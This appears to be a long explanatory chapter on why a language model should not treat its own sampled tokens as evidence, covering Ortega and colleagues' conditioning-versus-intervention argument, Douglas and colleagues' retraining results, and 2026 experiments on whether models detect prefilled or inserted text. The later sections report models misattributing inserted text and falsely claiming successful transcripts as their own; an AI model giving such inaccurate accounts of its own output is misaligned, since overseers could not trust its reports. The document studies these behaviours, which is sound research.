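For example, a base model might recommend a coat with probability 0.7, ask about walking or driving with probability 0.2, and recommend a hat with probability 0.1. Suppose the question has a reward of 1, the other replies have a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the question's weight by e², or about 7.4. After rescaling, the question has a probability of 0.65, the coat 0.31 and the hat 0.04. If β is 0.1, the question's probability rises to 0.9998. Without any penalty, the model should always ask the question, because it has the highest reward.

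The formula for *p*\* has the same form as Bayes's rule, with the base model as the prior and e<sup>*r*/β</sup> as the likelihood. The trained model generates text as if inferring which reply is likely, given that the reply wins approval. Active inference similarly represents preferences as high prior probabilities, so that the agent expects the outcomes it prefers. The training objective also amounts to minimising a divergence between the model's distribution and *p*\*. Sampling from *p*\* reproduces a distribution in which some replies are likely because people write them and others because the reward favours them.

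This also reduces the difference between rewards and preferences. A reward of β ln *c*(*x*) has exactly the same effect as multiplying the base model's probabilities by a preference *c*(*x*), so people can convert one into the other. Wen objects that rewards need constant human engineering and wants to replace them with preferences built into the agent, but someone still has to choose those preferences, such as the laboratory assistant's preference not to spill acid.

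The match with active inference is incomplete. The formula describes the best possible result, which real training only approximates, and some training uses little or no penalty. An organism's preferences concern its sensations, such as feeling warm, whereas a reward for a single reply may depend only on the text the model wrote. Training agents on the results of their tool calls makes the match closer, because the reward then depends on what happens outside the model. The formula also has no separate bonus for gaining information, so the model learns to ask about walking or driving only if someone rewards the question itself or if the answer leads to a better reward later in the conversation.

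Reward training also usually adjusts probabilities only for the model's own tokens. During the user's turn, the model's probabilities remain a forecast of what people write, and an unexpected message shows that the forecast was poor. During the model's turn, a probability of 0.65 for the question no longer has to match how often people ask it, because the program uses the probabilities to choose the reply. The same weights and calculation produce the probabilities in both turns.

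## Why a model's own tokens are not evidence about the world

A language model calculates probabilities the same way in the user's turn and its own, but a word should affect later predictions differently depending on who wrote it. When a user types "it is ten below outside", the words are evidence about the weather, because the user has probably looked at a thermometer. If the model samples the same words as a guess, no thermometer influenced them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, argue that a model trained only to predict sequences will treat both cases alike and so take its own guesses as evidence.

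The unrolled graph of a conversation already shows why this is a mistake. Given the context and the weights, a sampled token depends only on a random draw, which is independent of the outside world. If *T<sub>t</sub>* is a token the model writes and *E<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the outside just before, then

$$I(T_t;E_t\mid C_t,W)=0 .$$

A model samples each token from a distribution that it computes from the context, so the token adds no information about the environment, *E<sub>t</sub>*, beyond what the context already provides. After sampling a word, the model should therefore give every fact about the world the same probability as before. A token that the user writes comes from *E<sub>t</sub>*, so it can carry many bits of information about it.

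### Two boxes

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't show what the expert knew beforehand. Let θ be the box with the prize, which is equally likely to be either one, and let *a* be the box opened.

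Suppose the model watches the expert open box 1. By Bayes's rule,

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1 .$$

The model is right to be certain, because the expert would otherwise have opened box 2.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it imitates the expert by picking each box with probability 1/2, and it draws box 1. If it puts this choice into the same formula, its probability that the prize is in box 1 rises from 1/2 to 1. If it had drawn box 2, its probability for box 2 would have risen to 1 in the same way. In both cases it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize in the box it chose, but half the time that box contains a frog.

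In the formula, the model is conditioning on its choice, which means updating on it as evidence of what caused it. It should be intervening, which means setting the value itself and drawing no conclusion about causes. The notation for this is do(*a*). The model's random draw picks box 1 with probability 1/2 wherever the prize is, so

$$P(\theta=1\mid \mathrm{do}(a=1))=\frac{\frac12\times\frac12}{\frac12\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac12 .$$

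The probability of finding the prize also stays at 1/2. Opening box 1 then gives evidence, since a frog there means the prize is in box 2. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

Intervening correctly requires information about what causes what. Suppose a host waits for the choice and then hides the prize in the chosen box. Certainty that the chosen box holds the prize would now be correct, because the choice determines where the prize is. But the records would look the same as the expert's, with a prize in every opened box. A model that learned the probabilities in the records perfectly would still lack the information to distinguish the two situations.

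### The menu

Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined conversation between a customer and a fast-food chatbot. The customer asks what is on the menu, and the chatbot answers cheeseburgers. The customer says it's tacos, and the chatbot agrees. When the customer asks again, the chatbot goes back to cheeseburgers, and the exchange repeats.

To analyse such cases, they consider a user who writes *u*, a model that answers *m* and a user who replies *r*. Here θ stands for whatever the people who wrote the training text knew but the model can't see, such as the menu on the wall. If the model conditions on all three pieces of text, its belief about θ is

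$$P(\theta\mid u,m,r)\propto P(\theta)\,P(u\mid\theta)\,P(m\mid\theta,u)\,P(r\mid\theta,u,m).$$

If it treats its own contribution as an intervention, the belief is

$$P(\theta\mid u,\mathrm{do}(m),r)\propto P(\theta)\,P(u\mid\theta)\,P(r\mid\theta,u,m).$$

The factor *P*(*m* | θ, *u*), the likelihood of the model's own words, has dropped out. The words still appear in the last factor because a user's reply, such as "No", depends on them.

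An example with invented numbers shows how much this factor can matter. Suppose cheeseburgers and tacos are equally likely, and people who know the menu name the right dish 95% of the time. The model guesses cheeseburgers. Customers reply "No, it's tacos" 80% of the time when the restaurant serves tacos, and 10% of the time, by mistake, when it serves cheeseburgers. After that reply, a model that intervenes gives cheeseburgers a probability of 0.11. A model that conditions gives them 0.70, because it treats its own guess as if it came from someone who knew the menu.

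The imagined dialogue is an inexact illustration of the formula. If the chatbot's words count as evidence, its later statement that tacos are on the menu should also count, and should cancel out the first guess. The formula better explains why a model might resist a correction than why it would accept one and then forget it.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper. The context now contains a statement that Maxwell is the author, and in the training text, people who made such statements had usually seen the paper. So the model may then describe Maxwell's other work with confidence. If it gave "Maxwell" a probability of 0.1 before sampling the name, it should still assign a probability of 0.1 to Maxwell being the author afterwards.

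The same rule allows a model to rely on its own reasoning. If it calculated a 0.99 probability that the subtotal for a coat and a hat is 140, it can keep using 140 with that confidence. The confidence comes from the calculation, and writing the figure down doesn't increase it.

### Five slot machines

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines, or arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm chooses it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model imitates the expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm is best. The paper shows three runs for each method, with the best arm labelled 1.

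| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, last five choices | 3 3 3 3 3 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 2 5 |
| Intervening, last five choices | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 4 1 1 1 |

The conditioning model found the best arm in one run out of three, and the intervening model found it in all three. A single round shows why the conditioning model gets stuck. Each arm starts with a 1/5 probability of being the best. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The intervening model treats only the loss as evidence, and lowers the probability of arm 3 to 0.08. The conditioning model also treats its own choice as evidence, and that choice is six times as likely if arm 3 is the best. This outweighs the loss, so the probability rises to 0.33.

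Three runs per method are too few to measure how often either method fails. The printed runs also look too regular for the stated rules. Under those rules, even a model certain that arm 3 was the best would choose it with probability 0.6, yet the first conditioning run ends with arm 3 eighteen times in a row, which should happen about once in 10,000 attempts. The simulation may have used somewhat different settings from those described, but that wouldn't affect the calculation for a single round.

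### Factual and counterfactual teaching

Nobody can write down the causes behind ordinary text, so a language model would have to learn when to condition and when to intervene. Ortega and colleagues propose training it with two signals. For observations, they use what they call factual teaching, which penalises the model according to the surprisal of what actually came next, as in ordinary prediction.

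When the model has to act, it assigns probabilities to what the expert would do, then samples its own action, which stays in the record. The expert, who can see θ, then reveals what they would have done at that point. Training penalises the model according to the probability it gave the expert's action, then discards that action and continues from the model's own. This is counterfactual teaching, because the expert's action never takes place.

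In the boxes example, the model might open box 1 while the expert says "box 2", and the record then includes the frog in box 1. Over many such rounds, the box the model opens contains the prize half the time, so ordinary learning from these records gives the right answer of 1/2. The model's choices are no longer correlated with θ because it chose without knowing θ. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way ends up treating its past actions as interventions and its past observations as evidence.

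Recorded demonstrations can't supply the second signal. If the expert opens box 2 in a recording but the model samples box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 1 that time. A larger collection has the same flaw, since whoever made each recorded choice knew where the prize was. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning to act from recordings alone an open problem and said it would require assumptions about the hidden causes.

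A base model learns from recordings of this kind. Chat adds a difficulty, because the same word may be an action in one conversation and an observation in another. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a word and its intervened version as two different symbols, each of which the model has to learn. A sequence of three binary symbols then has 64 possible histories instead of 8. The role markers in a transcript can make the same distinction with fewer symbols, provided that training teaches the model to use them this way.

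Words in a model's turn can be evidence about the world if someone else put them there. For example, if a user who is going to a heated pool changes "jacket" to "swimsuit" in the model's reply, the new word is evidence about the user's plans. A model that treated everything in its own turn as an intervention would ignore that evidence.

### When the error disappears

Ortega and colleagues concede that the error is often small. It depends on a hidden common cause that influences both the action and what follows, as the position of the prize influences both the expert's choice and the contents of the box. If there is no such cause, or if the model can observe it, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. For example, a model that can read the label on the boxes learns nothing more about the prize's position from its own choice.

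The error also shrinks when observations are informative. Suppose that instead of objecting, the customer pastes in the printed menu, and this text is 1,000 times as likely if the restaurant serves tacos as if it serves cheeseburgers. The conditioning model now gives cheeseburgers a probability of 1.9% and the intervening model gives them 0.1%, so both will answer tacos. A model with a search tool can often obtain information this informative, so the error should matter most when a model guesses early and then writes at length without checking.

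### Expecting to play badly

Choosing a goal is an action too. Ortega and colleagues point out that a model that conditions on reaching its goal can learn false things about the world, just as it can from its choice of a box. Douglas and colleagues found that this kind of conditioning can also give a model false expectations about its own future behaviour. They call this predictor-policy incoherence, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

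In one example, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability 1/2 whatever comes next. Any other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to play two more, which is the only way to win from there, and half of those who start with a heart win. Among the winners, a third started with a diamond and two thirds with a heart, so if we ask the model for a winning player's first move, it gives hearts a probability of 2/3. But after a diamond, the same model would always play two more diamonds and win. It usually avoids the better opening because it predicts the rest of the game as if a random player would finish it.

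Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. In the first round, it opens with a diamond one time in three and always wins those games, while it wins half the games it opens with a heart, so its winning games are split evenly between the two openings. After retraining on them, it opens with a diamond half the time, then 2/3 of the time, then 4/5, with the odds doubling each round. Douglas and colleagues prove that in any game of finite length with finitely many states and actions, repeating this retraining approaches an optimal strategy, as long as the original players tried every action sometimes.

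They tested the idea by training a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses. They asked it for winning moves against a random opponent, then retrained it twice on 10,000 of the resulting games. The table gives averages over four repetitions, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth 0.5. Incoherence is the KL divergence between the moves the model predicts for a winner and for players in general.

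| | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | Incoherence, moving first | Incoherence, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose, but incoherence fell after the first round and rose again after the second. Douglas and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees a fall only in the long run. The experiment doesn't show that the scores improved because incoherence decreased, since practice on more winning games could have improved them anyway.

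Their other experiment tested the error about hidden causes more directly. A player opens a padlock by flipping 15 switches one at a time. The first ten digits of the code are always the same, but the last five change from game to game, and only the experts in the training data know them. Since these experts never flip a wrong switch, the model learns to expect success whenever a player seems to have finished. Douglas and colleagues then retrained the model on its own attempts, labelled as failures when the lock stayed shut. The divergence between its predicted success rate and the true rate fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

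After retraining, the model opened the lock in 17.1% of attempts, up from 16.3%. The gain was small, as expected, because nothing reveals the last five digits, but the model became much better at predicting when it would fail. A model trained from scratch on random attempts succeeded in only 0.05% of attempts, so learning from experts first was still worthwhile.

### Solipsism and retraining

In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, a preprint of an article for the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Esanu asks whether this fault could make language models solipsistic. She means that a model that can't distinguish its actions from its observations may increasingly lose touch with the world. She compares its output to a private language, whose rules only one speaker knows. Wittgenstein argued that such a language is impossible because, if nobody else could correct the speaker, thinking that one was following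 a rule would be the same as following it. Esanu accepts this, and claims only that models may develop a private language in a weak sense, by deviating systematically and increasingly from human language.

Her main example is a reading list on which ChatGPT might credit Ludwig Wittgenstein with *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, a book about him by Saul Kripke. She suggests that the model has learned the names of ten authors on the topic, has to fill an eleventh entry, and attaches the title to a name it has already used. But a model that hadn't learned who wrote the book could make the same mistake. To detect the fault that Ortega and colleagues describe, one would have to show that the model assigned a higher probability to Wittgenstein being the author after it had written his name.

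Esanu also compares counterfactual teaching to teacher forcing, a standard method in which the model always reads the recorded token next instead of the one it would have written. Counterfactual teaching is nearly the opposite, because it keeps the model's own choice in the record. Base models learn by teacher forcing, which is part of how the fault arises. Esanu concludes that recurrent networks, an older design that carries a memory from step to step, might suit the problem better than transformers. However, Ortega and colleagues say that their training would also work with a single function that reads the whole history, as a transformer does.

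Whether her worry about growing deviation holds depends on how developers retrain the model. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a model on its own text will only confirm its delusions. Douglas and colleagues find that retraining a model on its own actions removes its delusions. Both can be right, because the result depends on whether the training text records real outcomes. If the model writes "I open box 1 and find the prize" and this sentence becomes training text, the next model learns the same false certainty. If people instead open the boxes and record what they find, the next model learns that its guesses fail half the time.

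### How far post-training repairs the fault

By this reasoning, post-training stops a model from treating its own output as evidence about the world only when something outside the model checks that output. Training on example answers doesn't provide this check. If experts write the examples with a paper open, an assistant learns to name the paper's author confidently, even though it will later have to answer without the paper.

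Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check comes much closer. The model samples its own guesses, and the reward depends on whether they are right. If it names Maxwell and builds an argument on the guess, it will usually lose the reward, so training favours looking up the author or expressing doubt. Human raters who don't check answers may not correct this, since a confident paragraph about Maxwell looks equally good whether or not he wrote the paper.

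Even training on checked rewards is only part of the remedy. It usually leaves out the tokens that come from users and tools, so it lacks the factual half of the teaching that Ortega and colleagues propose. A model might learn to search at the right moment but still predict the results as if an expert had chosen the query.

On-policy distillation looks more like counterfactual teaching. The student model samples a text, and a second model, the teacher, gives its own probabilities at each step. The sampled words stay in place, and the teacher's probabilities show what it would have written instead. But the expert in the original scheme can see θ. A teacher that sees only the transcript may be misled by "Maxwell" just as the student was. To do what the expert does, it would also have to see the paper or the answer.

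Experiments on small transformers playing padlock and noughts and crosses can't show how much of the fault remains in current assistants, and Douglas and colleagues name full-scale language models as the next step. In 2026, Ehrlich and colleagues recovered a transformer's beliefs about two agents from its activations, but their transformer only observed the agents. If the transformer wrote one agent's part, researchers could measure the fault by checking whether sampling a word changed its beliefs about the hidden state, which it should not. Pezzulo and colleagues observe that the interactive stage of training is typically much shorter than the passive one, which gives some reason to expect that part of the fault survives.

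### Agents that must infer their own actions

Animals face a similar problem, since a touch on the skin may come from their own hand or from something else. Ortega and colleagues compare the efference copy, an internal copy of a motor command, with treating an action as an intervention. They also mention the hypothesis that efference copies are why people can't tickle themselves.

Much of the work on active inference uses agents without an efference copy, so they have to infer which actions they took from what they sense. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares such agents with others that keep an exact record of their actions. Both kinds had to learn how their moves changed their position, and both preferred to end up on a particular tile.

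The first task was a small T-shaped maze. Ten agents with a record and ten without one went through 100 episodes of three moves each, which allowed 64 possible sequences. The agents with a record reached the goal consistently from episode 33, apart from a few lapses, and those without one from episode 36, with slightly more mistakes. The second task was a grid of nine tiles, with 256 possible sequences of four moves, six of which were optimal. The first episode in which all ten agents succeeded was episode 37 for those with a record and episode 38 for those without. Success rates later fell below 50% in some episodes, with the deepest drops among the agents without a record, and then stayed mostly above 60%.

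The agents without a record of their past moves had to do much more computation because they needed a separate set of beliefs about where they had been for every sequence of moves they might have made, up to 64 sets in the maze and 256 on the grid. An agent with a record needs only one set. Tracking every possible sequence would be infeasible for text, since ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10<sup>47</sup> sequences. A transformer avoids this problem because its context preserves every token.

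The study shows that an agent can manage without an efference copy in simple surroundings. However, its agents could always see which tile they were on, so they could usually work out their last move from the change in position. Ortega and colleagues concede that the difference between conditioning and intervening hardly matters when observations are informative, as they were here. A maze in which the agents couldn't see their position would be a harder test.

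Another reason these agents avoided the error is that their model of the world treats the choice of moves and the starting state as independent, so no move can count as evidence of where they started. The conditioning model at the slot machines has a record of which arm it pulled, but still goes wrong because it learned from an expert whose choices did depend on the hidden state. A record of its own actions is therefore neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for an agent to avoid the error. The agent has to treat its choices as no evidence about hidden causes.

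A language model's context contains the exact words, but its role markers are a less reliable record of who chose them, because a prefill or an edit leaves the markers unchanged. The model's activations may also provide evidence of who chose a word. When the model processes "swimsuit", the activations at the previous position still encode the probability it gave that word, and if this was one in ten thousand, somebody else probably wrote it.

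## Experiments on whether models recognise their own tokens

So far we have sorted tokens into actions and sensations from outside, according to who chose them. Several recent experiments have looked for signs that models register this difference themselves.

There is a limit to what such experiments can find. Since the next activations are the same whoever chose a word, the model can at best compare the word with what it was likely to write. Suppose an outsider replaces the model's word half the time. If the model writes a particular word with probability *p* and the outsider writes it with probability *r*, then the probability that the model wrote it is

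$$\frac{p}{p+r}.$$

Assume the model and an outsider are equally likely beforehand to be the source of a token. If the model gave "swimsuit" a probability of one in 10,000 and the outsider types it one time in 100, the probability that the model wrote it is about 1%. If both would write "jacket" a quarter of the time, the probability is 1/2, and inspecting the context or the activations can't improve on it. Longer passages are easier to attribute because small differences accumulate. If each of 20 tokens is 1.5 times as likely to come from the outsider as from the model, the odds that the outsider wrote the passage are more than 3,000 to 1.

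A model could recognise its own text in three ways. It could use a trace of having produced the text, such as a plan or prediction still stored in earlier activations. It could rely on low surprisal or familiar style, as a reader may recognise an author without having read the book. Or it could rely on role markers and treat everything in its own turn as its own. Researchers can test for reliance on role markers by moving the same text from the model's turn to the user's, and for reliance on surprisal and style by substituting another author's text. To test for a trace, they have to change the stored activations while keeping the words the same.

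### Confidence on a model's own text

A model could recognise a text as its own without reporting it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) looked for signs of this in the entropy of models' next-token predictions, which is lower when a model is more certain. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. But the two kinds of text also differ in subject and role markers, so authorship alone may not explain the gap.

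In a more controlled test, the same model read answers to 20 questions, such as what causes earthquakes. It had written some of the answers, and four other chat models had written the rest. Each answer appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and without turn markers. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three conditions, and the difference was largest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on its chat version's answers as on the other models' answers, and the markers made only a modest difference.

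To check whether Llama's answers were simply easier to predict than other models' answers, Asvin G. and Lindsey had all five chat models read one another's answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Role markers can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's own text lowered its entropy even in the user's turn. A trace is also unlikely there, since the model had no plan to write those words at that point in the context. Low surprisal or familiar style would explain the result in all three positions.

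The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Asvin G. and Lindsey report in their abstract that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text, across model families and sizes. But when they compared answers to the same questions, the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with around 70 billion weights and essentially zero for models with around 2 billion.

They also followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through its training. The base model showed essentially no gap between its own text and other models'. Training on example answers produced a gap, but only in the assistant's turn. Elsewhere, the model was less certain about its own text than about other models'. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, extended the gap to all three positions, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks widened it. Recognition thus depended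 on the role marker at first and became independent of it later in training.

To find out how reading a token affects certainty, Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens to fixed contexts and measured the entropy of the next prediction. If *H* is the entropy before the token, *S* the token's surprisal and Δ*H* the change in entropy, the results roughly fitted

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta .$$

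In the earlier coat, hat and scarf example, the entropy was 0.80 nats, and "coat" and "scarf" had surprisals of 0.36 and 2.30. If *a* were 0.1 (an invented value) and β were zero, reading "coat" would lower the next entropy by 5.5%, and reading "scarf" would raise it by about 19%. The measured *a* was similar for the base model, the chat model reading web text and the chat model in a chat. But β was near zero in the first two cases and strongly negative in the chat, so chat formatting lowered entropy even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected.

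When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average surprisal equals the entropy, so the term with *a* averages to zero. Another author's words usually have higher average surprisal, which raises the entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found directions in the activations that represent the surprisal of the incoming token, and shifting the activations along them changed the output entropy. So low surprisal causes at least part of the effect, and chat formatting adds to it.

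Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret their findings as a shift from simulation to enaction. In simulation, a model predicts many characters without identifying with any of them. In enaction, it embodies one character and recognises that its outputs are actions that will affect its later inputs. They expected an enacting model to have low entropy because this reduces the noise that sampling introduces. Di Paolo and colleagues use "enaction" in a different sense, which concerns organisms that produce and maintain themselves.

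But they also suggest a simpler cause. Post-training may make a model more confident in the assistant's turn, so that its text contains fewer surprises, which makes it more confident still. This feedback would produce the gap even if the model represented nothing about the consequences of its words. It would also explain why the gap could appear after training on example answers the model hadn't generated. Low entropy is therefore weak evidence that a model treats its tokens as actions.

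### Changing the plan but not the words

Stronger evidence for a trace comes from experiments that alter activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on a word-association task, in which the model reads a sentence and replies with the word that comes to mind. Lindsey forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", then asked the model whether it meant to say that word or said it by accident. Models typically answered that it was an accident.

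Lindsey then repeats the run, but adds a pattern of activations associated with bread while the model processes the sentence, before "bread" appears. In successful cases, the model answers that it meant to say the word, and may invent a reason why the sentence made it think of bread. The text and role markers are the same in both runs, so they can't explain the change.

Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching pattern made Claude Opus 4.1 less likely to call the word an accident. Lindsey also ran trials with an unrelated word's pattern to rule out the disturbance itself as the cause. Adding the bread pattern after the forced word, while the model processed the question about it, had no similar effect, so the model's answer depends partly on activations from before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models, and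 Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

These stored activations need not contain an intention to say "bread". Adding the pattern probably also makes "bread" a more likely reply, so the model may only be checking how likely its earlier prediction made the word. Lindsey describes the probable mechanism similarly, as a check on how likely the output was given the earlier activations. The experiment therefore distinguishes a stored prediction from a fresh judgement of the text, but it doesn't show whether the model had planned to say "bread" or had only predicted it as a likely word.

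Asvin G. and Lindsey tried to separate these two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using eight pairs of requests. One request in each pair left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named a topic, such as haggis. Across 50 replies to each open request, the chat model repeated the same topic far more often than the base model did, which suggests that it settles on a topic before its first token. When the reply began with the prefill "Haggis is", the chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open request than after the request about haggis. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the paper's figure and discussion both support this result.) In the base model, entropy was lower after the open request.

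Asvin G. and Lindsey then asked the chat model directly whether researchers had written the beginning of its reply. They told it there was a 50% chance of this, and instructed it to answer the request, look for signs of a prefill such as an unnatural opening or an abrupt change of style, and end with a verdict. Before the verdict, they replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from the other request in the pair. The words in the context stayed the same, but later positions that drew on the request now received information from the other one.

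This changed the verdicts in both directions. When the model had chosen its own topic and correctly reported no prefill, inserting the activations from the request about haggis, or its equivalent, produced a false report in all eight topics for at least one timing of the change. The opposite test used the five topics in which the model reliably detected short prefills. Before the change, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards, the probability was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four topics. The change worked even when made only after the answer was complete, just before the model began its analysis.

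Asvin G. and Lindsey also split the replacement's effect into two parts, one along the directions that represent surprisal and entropy, and the other containing the remainder. The first part did not change the verdict, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. Llama's reports of a prefill therefore seem to depend on a different mechanism from the one that makes it more certain about its own text.

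Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between the reply and a stored intention. However, the activations they replaced contained the whole request as well as any plan. For example, after the replacement, the model was in effect comparing an answer about pizza with a request to describe haggis. A reader who had written neither could notice that mismatch. To isolate a plan, researchers would have to change the topic the model had settled on without changing its information about the request.

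### Eight models and their preferences

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) could not access most of their models' activations, so they varied the inserted text instead. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. Each model answered seven versions of every question, and Wang and colleagues kept only the questions on which its preference never changed. Eight models had enough of these questions to be tested.

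The researchers inserted text in one of three places: an unfinished passage of reasoning, the first 25 or so words of an answer, or a complete answer from an earlier turn. The text argued either for or against the model's usual preference. In the main tests, the model being tested had written the text itself, with the same weights, in a separate conversation where it was told to argue for one side.

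After the model had continued, Wang and colleagues told it in a further message that someone might have inserted text into its earlier turns, and asked whether it had generated all of that text. It could answer only "me" or "not me", without reasoning. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of insertions the model detects and the share of untouched replies it accepts as its own. A model that always answers "me" scores 50%, the same as guessing.

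Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of insertions that argued against its preferences, depending on where they were, and never disowned an untouched reply. Its balanced accuracy was therefore between 55% and 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, detecting 66% of inserted openings and wrongly disowning 2.6% of untouched ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 82%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were also above chance, but the other four models detected almost no insertions.

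Style was the main cue for the Claude models. When another model rephrased the insertions without changing their arguments, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus, 5.7 for Sonnet and 22.7 for Haiku. Whether the insertions argued against the model's preference had a much smaller effect, with factors below 2. For Gemini 3 Flash, rephrasing made no difference, but insertions that argued against its preference raised the odds by a factor of 3.7.

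Wang and colleagues also made insertions harder to detect by giving the model that wrote them five of the tested model's ordinary answers to imitate. Opus's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for openings, and from 9% to 0% for earlier answers. These insertions still argued for the option that Opus didn't prefer, so if Opus had been comparing them with a stored plan to give its usual answer, better imitation should not have hidden them so completely.

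Most of the weaker models can also detect insertions when the change of style is much cruder. The table gives the percentage of insertions detected after a model had rewritten them in pirate dialect, in capitals with exclamation marks, or in cute, misspelled internet speech.

| | Questions with a stable preference | Pirate dialect | Capitals | Cute internet speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 578 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
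| Claude Opus 4.5 | 652 | 93.2 | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 494 | 36.7 | 19.5 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 673 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 458 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 42.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 667 | 33.3 | 1.0 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-coder | 633 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 346 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 |

DeepSeek V3 accepted all 2,076 pirate-style insertions as its own. A model that relied entirely on role markers would answer this way, but so might one with a strong tendency to answer "me". Wang and colleagues add that extreme styles can draw a model into role-play, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the main results.

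Formatting can also reveal an insertion. When Opus detected inserted reasoning, it cited an unusual structure in 97% of its explanations, mainly a visible marker for private reasoning that it rarely writes in reply to casual questions. In a separate test on longer transcripts, the testing software had added hidden tags to messages from another model. Opus cited the tags as evidence, and removing them changed how often it denied writing the messages. Some models were also more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the task had succeeded.

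How the question is asked also matters. In one comparison, Opus's balanced accuracy on reasoning that argued against its preference was 72% with the standard question and 96% when it could reason before answering. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, the models almost never remarked on the replacement unprompted, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

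A model may also abandon an inserted argument without recognising it as foreign, so a change of course is not enough to show recognition. When inserted reasoning argued against its usual preference, Opus returned to that preference in 48.6% of cases, and in many of these it still said afterwards that it had written the reasoning itself. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, it returned to its usual answer in 86.8% of such cases, but its balanced accuracy in detecting the insertion fell to 52.7%. It tended to blame the question, or to treat the inserted text as its own mistake.

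### Where training draws the line

During training, software can keep an exact record of which tokens the model wrote. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used such a record to train models to answer questions with a search engine, rewarding them when their final answer was correct.

Applied to the passages that the search engine returns, this reward would train the model as if it had chosen their words. Jin and colleagues prevent this with a loss mask, *I*, which is 1 for a token the model generated and 0 for a retrieved one. If ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> is the training signal from token *t*, the signal from the whole run is

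$$\frac{\sum_t I_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t I_t}.$$

For example, if a run contains 100 tokens from the model and 500 from the search engine, only the model's 100 tokens count. Without the mask, five sixths of the terms would be for text the model didn't choose. The model still reads the retrieved passages, so they can influence what it writes next.

Jin and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights with and without the mask. Across seven sets of questions, training with the mask gave an average of 43.1% exactly correct answers, against 34.3% without it, and the results were better on every set. The comparison measures how well the model learns the task, so it doesn't show that the trained model recognises its own tokens.

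Other projects make the same distinction. *R1-Searcher* (2025) excludes retrieved documents from the loss and calls them "environment observations". *MaskSearch* (2025) excludes them during both training on example runs and reinforcement learning. *R-Search* (2025) excludes the documents but includes the evidence the model writes down from them, so the same fact can be excluded where it appears in a document but included where the model restates it. By 2026, the practice was a textbook rule. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to build the mask piece by piece during the run and have the program check it.

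*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) takes the opposite approach when training agents on an expert's recorded runs. The agent learns to predict both the expert's commands and the computer's output, with a weight that sets how much the output counts. The rationale is that predicting the output requires anticipating what a command will do. The deployed agent never has to write such output itself, but the study reports that training on it changes how agents explore under reinforcement learning.

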